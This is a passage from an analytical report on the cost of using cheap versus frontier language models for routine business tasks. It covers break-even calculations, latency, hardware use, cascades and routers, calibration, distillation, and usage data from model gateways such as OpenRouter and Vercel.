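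Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating meaningful human work should typically use the most powerful model available, because errors cost far more than model calls. In their tests on maths problems, reasoning models were more economical once an error cost more than one cent, according to the abstract, or 20 cents, according to the results section. Both thresholds are low, but reasoning models made far fewer errors on those problems, so the advice carries over to routine work only where the stronger model is also clearly more accurate. Often it is only a percentage point or two more accurate, and on AG News it did worse.

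### Set-up costs and break-even volume

RoBERTa's $32.98 leaves out the work of labelling, testing, hosting, monitoring and retraining. The number of calls needed to recover a set-up cost is:

break-even volume = set-up cost / saving per call

Assuming an illustrative set-up cost of $5,000 and no cost for extra errors, RoBERTa pays for itself after about 4.4 million reviews at the IMDB price gap of $1,142 per million reviews. If each extra error costs 5 cents, the errors reduce the saving by $805 per million reviews, and the break-even point rises to almost 15 million. Above about 7 cents per error, RoBERTa never pays for itself.

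Upkeep matters most at low volume. If monitoring and retraining cost $500 a month and the extra errors are harmless, a firm with a million reviews a month would recover its $5,000 in about eight months, while one with half a million would need nearly six years. The price of the alternative matters even more. If the alternative were Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, breaking even would take more than 800 million reviews, even with no upkeep.

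Labelling used to be a large part of the set-up cost. Hand labelling a training set the size of IMDB's would take about ten weeks and cost about $8,300 at $20 an hour. Language models can now do much of this work for very little. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled 20,000 pairs of accounting texts, at an estimated combined cost of about $59, excluding Gemini's reasoning tokens.

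The firm still needs real documents to train on, as a hospital study shows. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, trained Gemma 3 12B to identify whether bleeding described in head-scan reports was recent or old. Training on 2,000 real reports that GPT-4o had labelled raised Gemma's F1 from 66.7 to 84.5, compared with GPT-4o's own 85.0. After training on 2,000 reports that GPT-4o had made up, Gemma scored 64.5, slightly worse than with no training. The test had only 100 reports, but a 20-point gap is too large to be chance.

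Mansuri and colleagues count GPT-4o's labels and one training run as the cost of building the model. They leave out their own time and that of the radiologists who labelled 200 reports for validation and testing. A firm that copied this calculation would probably leave out most of its costs, because staff time is much more expensive than computing.

A job that runs only once seldom justifies building a custom model. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), linguists used GPT-5 to make 143,933 classifications of how English speakers use the verb "consider". The fees were about $104, so even a free custom model could have saved them no more than that.

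### Waiting time and throughput

A model can be fast by one measure of latency and slow by another. Median latency is the time within which half of all calls finish, while tail latency is usually the time that only 5% or 1% of calls exceed. On AG News, adding examples to Claude's prompt cut the median from 1.4 to 1.0 seconds, but the time that only 1% of calls exceeded rose from 4.6 to 5.8 seconds. For RoBERTa, that time was about half a second.

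Rare slow calls matter when one action depends on many calls. If a web page needs ten calls to finish before it can load, and slow calls occur independently, almost 10% of page loads will include at least one of the slowest 1% of calls. Users may give up waiting, or the software may time out and send the request again, which adds to the bill.

Time to first token is how long a person waits before a reply starts to appear. It matters when someone reads a summary as the model writes it. For labelling, it is almost the same as the total response time because a label is so short. On IMDB, GPT-4o's median time was 342 milliseconds to the first token and 345 milliseconds to the complete answer.

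Throughput is the number of answers per hour, and for overnight work it is often the only measure that matters. The linguists' job took 58.6 hours, or about 1.5 seconds per classification. Sending ten requests at a time could have cut that to about six hours if OpenAI's limits allowed it, though each answer would have taken just as long. The firm's million messages a month arrive at an average of one every 2.6 seconds, so nearly any model can keep up, except perhaps at the busiest times.

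When people have to wait for a model's answer, the firm can add the cost of their time to the price of each call. That cost is close to zero for a pipeline that runs overnight. Zellinger and Thomson found that with waiting priced at up to $5 a minute, reasoning models were generally the more economical choice only when an error cost more than $10.

### Idle hardware

RoBERTa's $32.98 covers only the time the processor spends on reviews, not idle time. At the same rates, running the server all month would cost about $139, and a million reviews would keep it busy for only a quarter of that time. Even then, RoBERTa would be far cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.5, because two ordinary processor cores cost so little.

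Graphics processors are much more expensive to leave idle. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H100 at $6.98 an hour and varied the number of requests. The cost follows from a simple formula:

cost per million output tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × output tokens per second)

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Median time to first token | Time exceeded by the slowest 1% |
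|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 s | 0.05 s |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 s | 0.08 s |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 s | 0.26 s |
| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 s | 0.99 s |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.56 s | 5.01 s |

The same model on the same chip costs 24 times as much per token at one request per second as at full load. But replies take longer to start at full load. If the firm promised to start 99% of replies within 0.3 seconds, it could run at 25 requests per second but not at 50, and would pay 18% more than the minimum. Lincoln and colleagues also accepted longer waits to save money when they processed their contracts together.

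Even one request per second is more than twice the firm's volume. Renting this processor all month would cost about $5,100, more than the bill for Fable 5.2. Patil used Microsoft's on-demand price, and the firm could pay less by choosing a cheaper chip or a long-term contract. But the price assumes that another customer pays for the machine's second processor; otherwise, the cost would double.

Buying hardware lowers the hourly cost but commits the firm for longer. Wani and colleagues, who work for the server maker Lenovo, estimate that owning and running a machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors costs $1.013 million over five years, or about $2.85 per processor per hour if the buyer has work for it throughout. They warn that cloud services may be cheaper for firms with light or irregular use.

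Many published break-even figures assume that the machine is fully occupied. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) compares the price of the hardware with the fees for as many tokens as it could generate during working hours, whether or not a firm needs that many. Mansuri and colleagues spread the cost of their processor over 4,500 reports an hour for 4,000 hours a year, or 18 million reports, which is far more head scans than any hospital performs in a year. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) does vary the volume. In one of its comparisons, a consumer graphics card takes 8,772 days (about 24 years) to pay for itself at a million tokens a day. At the firm's 17 million tokens a day, the same calculation gives about 17 months. It uses January 2026 prices, so the card would take longer to pay for itself against a hosted model that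 has since become cheaper.

### Privacy and stable behaviour

Some firms run their own model even though it costs more. A hospital that can't let patient records leave the building can't use a hosted frontier model at any price. It needs an open-weight model, which could be large, though a small one is easier to run on site. Mansuri and colleagues estimate that their Gemma model fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and Christou and Tsoumakas designed their relation extractors for the same kind of hardware.

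A firm that runs its own model also decides when that model changes. Sellers update hosted models and retire old versions, sometimes within months, and a hospital that validated one version then has to validate the next. A model's name doesn't always identify its version. When Moon requested GPT-5.4 mini by its general name, the replies came from a version dated 17 March 2026, and the same name may return a different version later. Valdes Gonzalez points out that a firm using an encoder can save the exact files, repeat old predictions and go back to an earlier version if an update makes things worse.

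For cheap hosted models, this retesting can cost more than the calls. If the seller replaced Haiku twice a year and each new test cost $1,000, the firm would pay $2,000 a year for testing and $660 for the model. Running its own model wouldn't save the full $2,000, because the firm would still have to check that model against new messages. A frozen encoder gives the same answer to the same message, but customers start writing about new products and kinds of fraud, and the encoder has to be retrained to handle them.

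## How can a system use cheap models for most work and frontier models for the rest?

So far the firm has been choosing one model for all its messages. It could instead use Claude Haiku 5.5 to sort the easy ones and pay for Fable 5.2 only on the hard ones. The difficulty is telling which messages are hard before a person or Fable has read them.

A router chooses a model from the request alone. It can be a hand-written rule, such as sending every request that contains "lawyer" to Fable, or a trained model. A cascade sends every request to the cheap model first and escalates it to the stronger one if the answer looks doubtful. The cascade can use the cheap model's answer as well as the request to make its decision, but each escalated request needs two calls and takes longer.

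Routing therefore suits live chat, where a user doesn't want to wait for a second attempt. In overnight labelling, a cascade's wasted first call hardly matters. If a fifth of the firm's messages went to Fable, a perfect router would save only $11 a month over a cascade, which is the cost of having Haiku read those 200,000 messages first.

### What a cascade costs

The average cost of an item in a cascade is:

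expected cost = cheap price + share escalated × frontier price

This is lower than the cost of sending everything to the frontier model when:

share escalated < 1 − cheap price / frontier price

Haiku costs an eightieth as much as Fable on the firm's messages, so a cascade that tries Haiku first saves money as long as it sends fewer than 98.75% of them on to Fable. If the first model is Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs a quarter as much as Fable, the limit is 75%.

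If a fifth of the messages escalate from Haiku to Fable, the firm pays $935 a month, of which $880 goes to Fable. Halving Haiku's price would save about $28, while cutting the escalation rate from 20% to 19% would save $44. Once the first model is this cheap, the firm can save more by escalating fewer messages than by finding an even cheaper first model.

A cascade also has to get the answers right. Suppose a cheap model costs $0.05 per thousand items and a frontier model costs $1. Out of 1,000 items, the cheap model gets 80 wrong and flags 200 as doubtful, including 60 of the wrong ones. The frontier model then gets 90% of the flagged items right, leaving 20 errors. Together with the 20 errors the cheap model didn't flag, that makes 40 errors, so the cascade is 96% accurate. It costs $0.25, a quarter of the price of using the frontier model for every item.

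The frontier model's 90% accuracy applies only to the hard items. The table uses an assumed accuracy of 99% for the others. It also includes a stricter setting that flags 400 items and catches 72 of the 80 errors.

| Set-up | Errors per 1,000 | Cost per 1,000 | Price of each further error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 80 | $0.05 | |
| Cascade, 200 items flagged | 40 | $0.25 | 0.5 cents |
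| Cascade, 400 items flagged | 30 | $0.45 | 2 cents |
| Frontier model only | 28 | $1.00 | 27.5 cents |

A buyer who loses 17 cents per error, like the firm with its misfiled messages, should choose the stricter cascade and stop there.

These savings depend on the cheap model flagging the items it is likely to get wrong. If it flagged 200 items at random, they would include only about 16 of its errors, and the system would make about 70 errors for the same $0.25.

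The best-known early cascade is *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It called models from cheapest to most expensive. After each answer, a small scoring model built on DistilBERT estimated whether the answer was right, and if the score was too low, the system called the next model. On news headlines about the price of gold, the cascade matched GPT-4's accuracy at 98% lower cost. That was the best of several results; the saving was 73% on legal sentences and 59% on questions about a passage. The scoring model needed labelled examples of the task. A firm that has those could train an encoder to label the inputs directly, and should try that first for a job like sorting messages.

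### Confident mistakes

A cascade can't correct an error that the cheap model doesn't flag. In the example, even a flawless frontier model would leave the system at 98% accuracy, because 20 errors never reach it. Some of these errors will be isolated, but others may share a cause. If customers call cancelling "pausing my plan" and the firm's instruction doesn't cover that phrase, Haiku could file every such message under billing with high confidence.

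An encoder gives its top label a probability, which software can use as a measure of confidence. For a model that writes text, software can use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, but many sellers don't return them. The firm could cheaply ask the model how sure it is, but models often report high confidence even when they are wrong. The firm could also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Five calls per item would raise the cost of the 200-flag cascade from $0.25 to $0.45 and lower the break-even share from 95% to 75%. Some tasks allow better checks. Ordinary code can flag an invoice whose lines don't add up, and a small checking model can look for unsupported claims in a summary.

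A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. To test this, staff label a sample, group the answers by score and compare each group's average score with its accuracy. Suppose the model is about 95% confident in 500 of its labels and 430 of them are right. Its accuracy is 86%, so it is overconfident by nine points. If the firm escalates only answers that score below 90%, all 70 of those errors will get through. A common summary measure averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

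calibration error = sum over groups of (share of items in group × |accuracy − average score|)

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that a simple correction often works well. The software divides every label's score by the same constant before converting the scores into probabilities. An engineer chooses the constant that best fits a labelled sample. A constant above one makes the model less confident without changing which label scores highest.

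For a cascade to work, wrong answers have to score lower than right ones, and calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A model that is right 92% of the time and gives every answer a score of 92% is perfectly calibrated, but the firm can't use those scores to choose which answers to escalate.

If they do, the firm can set its threshold by applying the earlier rule for avoided errors to each message. Fable costs 0.44 cents per message. If an error costs 17 cents, escalating pays when Fable is at least 2.6 percentage points more likely than Haiku to be right. If Fable gets 97% of such messages right, the firm should escalate whenever Haiku's calibrated confidence is below about 94%. For a possible fraud report with $50 at stake, an accuracy gain of 0.01 percentage points is enough, so the firm should escalate nearly all of them.

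It should also check some of the answers that Haiku didn't flag. In the example, 20 of the 800 unflagged answers are wrong, so a random sample of 200 would contain about five errors. Fable could recheck 200 of the firm's messages for 88 cents, and staff would need to read only those on which the two models disagree. Staff would still miss any mistakes that both models make.

### Routers

A router has to predict whether the cheap model's answer will be good enough before that model has produced one. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) trained routers on votes from a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Each router estimated the chance that GPT-4's answer would beat one from Mixtral 8×7B, a much cheaper open-weight model, and sent the request to GPT-4 if that chance was high enough. The best routers kept 95% of GPT-4's score while cutting costs by more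 than 85% on a set of conversations, 45% on exam questions across many subjects and 35% on school maths. But Mixtral alone reached about 90% of GPT-4's score on the conversations, so the best router there closed only about half of the gap between the two models.

Running the router also takes time and money. *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing* (Johnson and Lee, 2026) tested whether models with one to four billion parameters could do the job. The small model sorts each request into one of six groups, such as simple coding, complex reasoning or work for an agent, and a lookup table lists which model to use for each group. Unlike a score from a trained router, the group name is something a person can read and overrule.

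Johnson and Lee decided before testing that a usable router had to sort prompts into the right groups with 85% accuracy and answer 95% of requests within two seconds. No model met both conditions. In a first test on 60 prompts, Qwen2.5-3B sorted 78% correctly and was the only one of three small models to get any right in all six groups. In a second test with simulated traffic, it got 79.3% right and took just under a second on a typical request. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 got 83.0% right, but its slowest 5% of answers took about 2.3 seconds or more.

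The second test sent 400 requests to each model but contained only 60 different prompts, so the margin of error is about ten points. The small model's true accuracy might be above the 85% line or well below it. The study also scored the group names the models chose, not the final answers. Mistaking a simple request for a complex one only wastes money, while the opposite mistake can produce a bad answer, but the accuracy score counts both equally. The study also didn't include a fine-tuned encoder, which Johnson and Lee acknowledge might do better and answer in under a tenth of a second.

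The study puts the small router's marginal cost at zero because there is no fee per request, but renting the graphics processor costs about $0.75 an hour, or almost $550 a month. That is ten times what the firm would pay to have Haiku sort all of its messages. A routine pipeline seldom needs such a router, because its developer knows which program sorts messages and which one summarises contracts, and can pick a model for each when building it. Routers are more useful for chatbots and agents, which receive a mixture of requests.

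Companies report large savings from routing but give few details. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a report in The Information that AT&T, after it started using a router, cut the cost of some advanced tasks by as much as 56% while quality fell by 2%. The newsletter presents this as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, which the quoted report doesn't support. Companies also tend to change other things when they install a router, and those changes can save money too. According to State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026), researchers at the software company Writer cut the cost per task by 41% by changing only the software that organised calls to the same six models. A before-and-after comparison like AT&T's can't separate the savings due to routing from those due to other changes.

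### Training a small model on a large model's answers

In distillation, a small model learns from a frontier model's answers, as the contract and head-scan models described earlier did. If Fable supplies the training labels, the firm should still test the small model on messages labelled by people, because a test against Fable's labels would only measure how closely the small model matches Fable.

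*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) described the original form of the method, in which the small model learns from the large model's probabilities as well as its chosen answers. Probabilities of "70% billing, 25% cancellation" show that the large model was unsure and that the message resembled a cancellation request, which the label "billing" alone would not show. Sellers of closed models seldom provide full probabilities, so firms usually train on the answers alone.

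A firm that runs a cascade can distil the frontier model's answers to escalated messages into the cheap model as it goes, if it can retrain that model. Escalated messages are the hardest ones for the cheap model, so training on those answers can reduce how many it escalates. Reducing the escalated share from 20% to 10% would lower the firm's Fable bill from $880 to $440 a month.

The frontier model in the example gets a tenth of the flagged items wrong, so training the small model on unchecked answers would pass on some of those mistakes. The training data would also miss the small model's confident errors, because the system never escalates them. The firm needs the random checks here too, or retraining could leave the model's most persistent mistakes uncorrected.

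### How much of an agent's work can small models do?

An agent makes many model calls to complete a task, and some are routine even when the task isn't. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (June 2025) argue that small models should handle most of an agent's calls. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models under ten billion parameters. They recommend logging an agent's calls, grouping similar ones, and fine-tuning a small model for each group.

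The paper estimates how many calls small models could take over in three open-source agent frameworks.

| Framework | What it does | Calls a small model could handle | Work left for a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Writes software with agents in different roles | About 60% | Design decisions and debugging |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows | About 40% | Multi-step reasoning and long conversations |
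| Cradle | Operates programs through the screen | About 70% | Unfamiliar screens and unexpected errors |

Belcak and colleagues estimated these percentages by looking at what each framework uses its model for and judging how much of that was repetitive. They didn't replace the calls with a small model and measure how many tasks still succeeded. Such a test matters because errors accumulate over a task. If a small model handles six steps and gets each one right 98% of the time, it will get all six right in only 89% of tasks, assuming errors are independent.

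The claim that small models cost 10 to 30 times less comes from a separate comparison of the computing, energy and time needed to run a model with seven billion parameters and one with 70 to 175 billion, not the prices buyers pay. The reduction applies only to calls moved to the smaller model. If all calls initially cost the same, moving 40% of them to a model ten times cheaper would cut the total bill by 36%, and moving 70% to one 30 times cheaper would cut it by 68%. Routine calls are probably shorter than the others, so the real savings would be smaller.

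The authors work at Nvidia, and one also holds a university post. Nvidia sells chips for models of every size and publishes its own small models, so it isn't obvious whether it would benefit more from demand for small models or large ones.

Later tests support parts of the argument. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters to do separate jobs alongside a frontier model. The larger one came within one F1 point of the best open-weight screening model at checking prompts and replies for safety. It also beat eight open models of similar size on a test of using tools under a written policy. These comparisons show that training for one job helps, but they don't show that a small model can replace a frontier model in an agent. On *ExtractBench Pro*, where a single model did the whole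 job as an agent, the cheap models did far worse than the frontier ones. Belcak and colleagues propose moving only the routine steps to small models, which neither study tests.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa also used their small models for speculative decoding, which divides the work within a single answer. The small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping them up to the first one it rejects. If the large model accepts each token with probability a, and the small model drafts k at a time, the average number of tokens gained per pass is:

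(1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

With four drafted tokens and an 80% acceptance rate, the large model produces 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. It checks every token, so answer quality doesn't suffer, but the buyer still needs the large model for the whole answer. The reported speed-up for one user was as high as 6.6 times in a simulation, because the chip it assumes has been designed by the researchers' company, Exstill, but not yet manufactured.

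Companies that divide agent work between models often use large, cheap ones for the routine part. The Next Web's *A million words costs $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek* describes how Telnyx, a communications company, runs 1,400 agents. Fable plans the work, open-weight models carry it out, and a mid-priced OpenAI model reviews the results. Cursor, which makes coding software, estimated that building a web browser would cost just over $10,000 with GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with a mixture of its own cheap Composer model and Claude Opus 4.8. Cursor sells Composer, and the mixture also used a different frontier model, so the comparison doesn't show how much dividing the work saved.

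### Harvey's legal assistant

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, was using a cheap model that could call an expensive one. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, Harvey did its own training of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and gave it a tool for calling Claude Fable 5 when a task looks too hard. Because GLM-5.2 itself determines when to use the tool, this setup avoids the cost of a separate router, but GLM-5.2 won't call Claude Fable 5 if it fails to detect its own mistake.

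GLM-5.2 is a large model, with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of which it uses for each token, according to Latent Space. It costs $4.40 per million output tokens, while Fable cost $50 at the time. Harvey's arrangement is therefore evidence about cheaper open-weight models, not about models small enough to fit on a single graphics card.

A model passes a task on Harvey's public benchmark of legal work only if it meets every requirement listed for that task. In independent tests by Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 passed 14.2% of the tasks and GLM-5.2, without Harvey's training, passed 7.5%. The gap is a reason to let GLM-5.2 call Fable 5 for help, though Fable 5 also fails most of these tasks.

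The best evidence on whether a cheaper model does better when it can ask a frontier model for help comes from a test of an earlier pair of models. Fireworks, which trains and hosts open-weight models, worked with Harvey to test GLM 5.1 on 100 of the benchmark's tasks. GLM did the research and drafting and could ask Claude Opus 4.7 for guidance at any point.

| Set-up | Tasks passed, of 100 | Total cost | Cost per task passed |
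|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | $75 | $6.82 |
| Kimi K2.6, fine-tuned | 15 | $84 | $5.60 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | $121 | $10.08 |
| GLM 5.1 with Opus 4.7 as adviser | 18 | $368 | $20.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | $560 | $50.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 | $68.14 |

GLM requested advice an average of 0.83 times per task, usually while checking its work, and then worked for longer than it did alone. Each request added about $3, including the cost of the extra work that followed. With only 100 tasks, the difference between 18 and 14 could easily be chance, so it is safest to conclude that the pair roughly matched Opus for 39% of the cost. Some of the improvement may also come from GLM spending longer on each task. Testing a version of GLM that had to recheck its work without an adviser would have helped separate the effect of the advice from that of the extra time.

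Fine-tuning can also improve a cheap model, without an adviser. Fireworks trained Kimi on Kimi's own successful attempts, using no answers from frontier models. The fine-tuned model passed three fewer tasks than GLM with its adviser, a difference that could again be due to chance, and cost less than a quarter as much.

In August 2026, Harvey reported on a version of GLM-5.2 it had trained for its document-review product, which extracts facts from up to 10,000 documents at a time. The model beat the best comparison models by 3.6 points for answers and 12.1 points for citations, at about a tenth of the cost per table cell. It also learned to leave a cell empty when a question didn't apply to a document. This work is much closer to the routine tasks in this report than the benchmark's long assignments are, and the cheap model scored higher without needing an adviser.

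The same account introduced Tenet, a general legal model that Harvey built on the open-weight Kimi K3. Tenet can pass particular jobs to specialised models. Training it took about 150 Nvidia B300 processors for two months. Wani and colleagues estimated that owning such a processor costs $2.85 an hour, which would put the hardware alone at more than $600,000. Harvey also paid experts to write and check training data. A company can recover these costs only if its model bills are very large.

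*AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, as customers used its agents more. By then, serving customers was costing Harvey about $1.50 per dollar of revenue. The margin became positive again after Harvey released Tenet and made other changes to how it uses AI, so Tenet may not be the only cause. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks.

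## Which models do businesses use for which kinds of work?

Harvey's move to open-weight models is one company's decision, so for a broader view researchers use data from marketplaces and gateways, which pass requests from many customers to many models and count the tokens. In August 2026, open-weight models handled more than half of the tokens on one large gateway but accounted for only a seventh of the spending. The data provide much less evidence about routine pipelines, because these services sort requests by subject or application and rarely by task, such as classification, extraction or summarisation.

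### What OpenRouter and Azure record

Demirer and colleagues combined data from OpenRouter with records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. OpenRouter publishes each model's prices and token counts and breaks down a sample of requests by subject. The Azure records show each business customer's daily use of each model from July 2023 to June 2025. OpenRouter handled more than 100 trillion tokens in 2025, while Azure's model service handled about that many in the second quarter alone.

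The researchers compared the models' capabilities using an index from Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks into one score. On their scale, GPT-3.5 scored 0.08, GPT-4 scored 0.24, and the best model of December 2025 scored just over 0.7. The benchmarks include graduate-level science questions, competition maths, programming and reasoning over long documents, but none tests routine work such as sorting customer messages. The researchers warn that equal steps on the scale may not be equally useful to buyers.

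### How capable are the models that buyers choose?

In January 2025, half of OpenRouter's tokens came from models scoring about 0.30 or less. By December, the median score had risen to 0.44 as users moved to newer models, but 90% of tokens still came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, clearly below the best model on sale. Azure's customers, who are probably larger and better established than OpenRouter's, also did most of their work with models below the frontier.

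The gap between the most-used models and the best ones seems to have narrowed since December. According to Tunguz's *model release exhaustion*, the most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of 10 August 2026 averaged about 77% of the best score available anywhere. The December midpoint was at most 63% of the best score, though a midpoint and an average aren't strictly comparable. The August mix cost about $0.50 per million tokens, a fortieth of the price of Claude Fable 5.

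Demirer and colleagues found that capability also varied by subject. Over the 30 days to 6 December 2025, the average score was 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Translation users paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while people working on search engine optimisation (writing web pages to rank well in search results) paid $1.40.

The researchers take the high prices as a sign that buyers pay more for capability when the stakes are high. That explanation fits programming better than the rest of the data. Legal users paid $0.16, about a ninth of what search optimisers paid, even though a mistake in a contract usually costs more than a badly ranked web page.

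The average price for a subject may also depend on very few buyers or models. Demirer and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

concentration = sum over models of (percentage share)²

The concentration score reaches 10,000 when one model has the whole market. Translation scored close to 8,000 over 2025. If only two models had shared the category, one of them would have had about 89% of it. The $0.17 may therefore be close to the price of a single popular model, chosen by a few large applications.

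These choices show what buyers were willing to pay for, but not how accurate the models were. A firm might use a cheap model because it tested the model and found the extra errors harmless, or because nobody has checked the output.

### Programming and the size of open models

Aubakirova and colleagues, who all work for OpenRouter or the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found in OpenRouter's own records that programming rose from about 11% of the platform's tokens to more than 50% during 2025. The starting figure is less certain than the later one because consistent subject labels were available only from May of that year. Demirer and colleagues also put programming at nearly half of recent use, with role-play and technology at about 15% each. Both studies cover OpenRouter, so their agreement doesn't show that businesses elsewhere have a similar mix of uses.

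The OpenRouter study also provides the most direct evidence on model size, showing that open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones even though developers kept releasing new small models. Token totals for each developer are consistent with that shift. From November 2024 to November 2025, DeepSeek's open-weight models, including the very large V3, handled 14.4 trillion tokens. Google's open-weight models, including the small Gemma models that did well in several of the tests described earlier, handled 0.8 trillion.

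This is evidence against the idea that small models are taking over hosted work, but the data has a large gap. OpenRouter doesn't record use on firms' own hardware, where small models are the easiest to run. Some firms may try a small model on the platform and then download it once their volume grows, so small models' share on OpenRouter could fall even if their total use were rising. Use of small models could also be growing on the platform itself, only more slowly than use of large ones.

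Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models of all sizes reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, and described roughly 30% as the current equilibrium. Demirer and colleagues found larger swings on the same platform. By their count, the open-weight share rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as closed models from xAI became popular.

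### Open-weight models on Vercel's gateway

The most detailed figures for 2026 come from Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Its gateway handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, and customers can switch models by changing one line of code. The table takes its August figures from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026) and the rest from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

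| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | just under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The rise continued into the autumn. In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that open-weight models had passed 70% of the gateway's tokens for the first time. The widely quoted 62% in Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) covers only one day, Saturday 22 August. Businesses probably send a smaller share of the traffic on Saturdays, so the 56% for all of August is a better guide.

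Closed models handled about 43% more tokens on the gateway in July than in June, even though their share fell, because total volume grew by 59%.

Vercel estimates spending by multiplying each customer's use by the published list price, so its figures don't reflect private discounts. On this measure, an open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one in August, but prices varied widely among open-weight models. Almost all of the July increase in their share of spending came from Moonshot and Z.ai, the makers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Those two models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's and are designed for long tasks by agents, so a firm looking for a cheap way to label messages would have little reason to choose either.

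Vercel doesn't report parameter counts, so its data can't show how much work small models do. At least one of the models behind the increase, GLM-5.2, is very large. DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek's cheapest model, was the most used in July, with nearly a fifth of all tokens.

Vercel's method also leaves out many small open-weight models. Its open-weight shares of tokens and spending count only four developers that serve their own models on the gateway: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. They exclude Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which other companies host. If the firm sorted its messages with the four-billion-parameter Gemma model through Vercel, those tokens wouldn't count as open-weight.

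The open-weight figures also leave out cheap closed models. In July, 85% of the tokens OpenAI added on the gateway went to GPT-5-Nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level. Per token, GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth of the gateway average and V4 Flash a sixteenth. Anthropic's cheapest model at the time, Haiku 4.5, cost about two-thirds of the average, so customers could save much more by leaving Anthropic than by switching to Haiku. Anthropic closed most of that price gap in October with Haiku 5.5, so the summer figures may understate how well it can now compete for work that customers give to cheap models.

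The average price per token across the whole gateway fell by 13.6% in July. Vercel calculates that it would have stayed about the same if customers had kept their June mix of models, so the fall came from their choices rather than from price cuts. In August the average fell by another 23.2%, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). In July, a quarter of the teams with substantial use cut their cost per token by more than 30%, but another quarter paid at least 20% more. The first group had mostly been paying above the average and the second below it, so some firms that started with cheap models were switching to more expensive ones.

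### Which applications use expensive models?

Vercel also groups use by type of application. In June, back-office agents used 5% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for 14% of spending, the most per token of any application type. Products for businesses accounted for 46% of tokens and 60% of spending, compared with 43% and 26% for consumer products, so a business token cost about twice as much as a consumer one.

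Vercel says customers pay more where a mistake would do more harm. A person can quickly correct a poor answer from a personal assistant, but an error in back-office work may lead to a legal or financial loss. The rule for avoided errors follows the same reasoning. The June figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because back-office agents may also need more capable models to finish their tasks.

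The April figures in Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* contradict this explanation. They put back-office agents at 15% of tokens and 5.8% of spending, which would make them cheaper per token than personal assistants. Yet according to the same report, Anthropic, an expensive provider, handled 71% of back-office tokens. Vercel may have swapped the two back-office numbers, since 5.8% of tokens and 15% of spending would be close to the June result. The April token shares for all applications also add up to 120%, and the spending shares to about 80%. Counting some applications in more than one group could explain the first total but not the second, so the June figures are safer to use.

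Consumer applications moved to cheap models fastest. Google's models, mostly the cheap Flash ones, processed 57% of personal-assistant tokens in June. In July, Google's share fell by more than half while DeepSeek's more than tripled, which accounts for much of DeepSeek's growth on the gateway. Personal assistants handle whatever their users ask, so this growth is weak evidence about model use in software that applies one fixed instruction to many documents.

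Even within coding, a provider's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of spending. In July, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding tokens on Vercel's gateway, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the coding spending. Some developers may use DeepSeek for simple edits and Claude for difficult ones, as the routing systems described earlier do, while others may use only one of the two. Vercel's totals don't show how common each practice is.

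### How many models does one business use?

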